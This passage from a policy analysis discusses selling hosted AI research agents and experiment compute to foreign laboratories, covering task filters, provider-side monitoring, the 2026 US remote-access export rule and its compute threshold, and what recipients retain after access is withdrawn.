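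Even an accurate filter would therefore block a lot of innocent work. Suppose 1% of 10,000 software tasks are AI research, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 90 research tasks and 198 others, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A company with millions of customers would probably not tolerate that error rate. A state-to-state deal with a single recipient would be easier to police, since the provider could review whole projects and ask people to explain unclear cases.

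A provider can more easily enforce a narrower rule, such as one that lets agents work on applications and small models but bars them from preparing training runs above a certain size. An agent usually needs to know the size of a planned run to do its job. But under this rule the recipient could still use agents for small experiments, where they have been most successful so far.

Close monitoring would also show the recipient's ideas, failures and unpublished results to the provider, which may be a competitor. GovAI mentions the related problem that sharing can create dependencies, which leading states may use to influence recipients. A recipient could ask for an independent monitor or for limits on what the provider's own researchers can see. Without such protection, it might keep its best ideas away from the hosted agents and so get less help with its most important work.

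### When the provider runs the experiments too

Some agents need no machine on the customer's side. In the standard version of Anthropic's service, Anthropic's servers run both the model and the code. For most customers, running the code takes only a small amount of work on ordinary processors. If the provider added AI chips and let the agent train models on them, the customer would get both labor and experiment compute from abroad.

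The recipient would then no longer be short of chips, so the argument from scarce compute would have little force, whatever the elasticity of substitution. The resulting rise in research effort would not be evidence that labor can replace experiments, because the recipient would be running more experiments.

The two arrangements differ by degree. An agent that spends a minute on the provider's processors checking that its code runs has used a trivial amount of the provider's compute for an experiment. The distinction starts to matter when the provider's chips train or evaluate models that the recipient would otherwise have had to test on its own chips. A contract could set the limit in chip-hours, which the provider can measure exactly.

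The provider gives up more under this arrangement but keeps more control. It can limit the size of each run, see what every run was for and stop a run that breaks the agreement. It could also let the recipient see the results but not download the trained models. If the provider then withdraws, the recipient loses labor, chips and models all at once. A bargain that has to prevent one particular kind of training might be easier to enforce this way than with hosted labor alone, provided the agreement also covered the recipient's own chips.

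The US Bureau of Industry and Security addressed one version of this case in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. The rule warned companies that rent out computing power about helping to train certain advanced models for customers from outside a listed group of countries. There was a "substantial risk" that the model's weights would then leave the country without a license, and the company might have aided a violation. The warning concerned the finished model, not the small tests that led to it. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

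### Whether the US remote-access rule covers hosted agents

For many years, US export controls on chips depended on where the chips were located. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

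The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a company to get a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau decides on applications case by case. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license to continue serving them.

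Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across a data center or a group of linked ones. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $13 million a year. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, they could do six training runs of 10^24 operations each in a year, which is enough for a serious program of experiments but not for frontier training.

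The rule's main target is clearly rented chips in foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the purpose as preventing companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Neither the press release nor the rule's summary mentions hosted models or agents.

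Whether the rule also covers hosted agents seems to depend partly on where they run. The license requirement applies when chips leave the United States, move between foreign countries or change use within a foreign country. An agent that runs on chips in an American data center involves none of these, so the rule appears not to cover it, even if the customer is Chinese. The bureau has also long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they can't download the software and don't receive controlled technology. Wiley says the new rule considerably narrows this position but doesn't entirely overturn it.

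It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that the provider runs in a foreign data center. A customer who sends a question to a model doesn't control the chips that process it, and might not have "access to computing power" in the usual sense. But the rule includes indirect access and computing power provided "for" a company as well as to it, and the bureau's background section mentions running advanced models as well as training them. A regulator could read those words broadly enough to include a large number of hosted agents. The summary and background don't settle the question, but the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still clarify it.

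If hosted agents counted toward the threshold, it would affect serious users. In the earlier illustration, the chip cost of agents for a laboratory of 300 researchers was $27 million to $42 million a year. That is two to three times the cost of running 760 H100s, so the laboratory's provider would need a license.

The rule would apply much more clearly if the experiments ran on the provider's machines. Above the threshold, a foreign data center that trains test models for a Chinese laboratory is providing it with computing power, whether a person or an agent submits the jobs.

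The rule could also make hosted agents more attractive in countries that the remote-access provision doesn't target. Exporting advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now requires a license, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian laboratory may therefore find it harder to buy its own chips, but this rule doesn't stop it from using American agents or renting American chips. Hosting increases the number of experiments when the recipient is short of chips rather than money, as this laboratory would be.

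The United States now regulates chips much more closely than access to models. Morrison Foerster notes that the same rule removes the export classification for AI model weights. This leaves most decisions about selling the research work of agents in American data centers to foreign customers with the companies that sell it.

### What remains after access ends

A chip stays useful for years after the sale and the seller can't easily take it back, whereas a provider can stop hosted labor within minutes. In the worked example, if λ = 0.5, a recipient's progress slows by about 36% when it has to go back to its own agents.

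Withdrawing access ends the recipient's faster progress, but the recipient keeps what it has already made. Both companies' 2025 terms gave customers ownership of the output. The recipient still has the code, experimental results and trained models on its disks, and its researchers remember which methods worked. At the same λ, two years of full access would leave the recipient a little over a year ahead of where it would have been with only its own agents, if improvements didn't get harder to find.

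Some of the gain would fade, because a trained model soon falls behind newer ones and code that nobody on the staff understands is hard to maintain. Levy Yeyati's warning about buyers who lose their skilled workers applies here, because a recipient that let its own researchers go would lose bargaining power and much of the code's value. Methods last longer than models or code. If an agent finds a way to halve the compute each experiment needs, the recipient can use it on every later experiment.

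A provider's threat to withdraw access is more useful for influencing what a recipient does next than for limiting what it has already achieved. The threat is weaker if the recipient has good alternatives, such as an open-weight model only a few months behind. Using the threat too readily, or in unrelated disputes, gives every other recipient a reason to keep its own agents running.

Granting access in stages would help with some of this. The provider could start with an older model and a small quota, then offer newer models and a larger quota as the recipient shows restraint, so that neither side would lose much from an early breach. But the small quota would protect the provider less than it might expect, because the first few agents help the recipient most.
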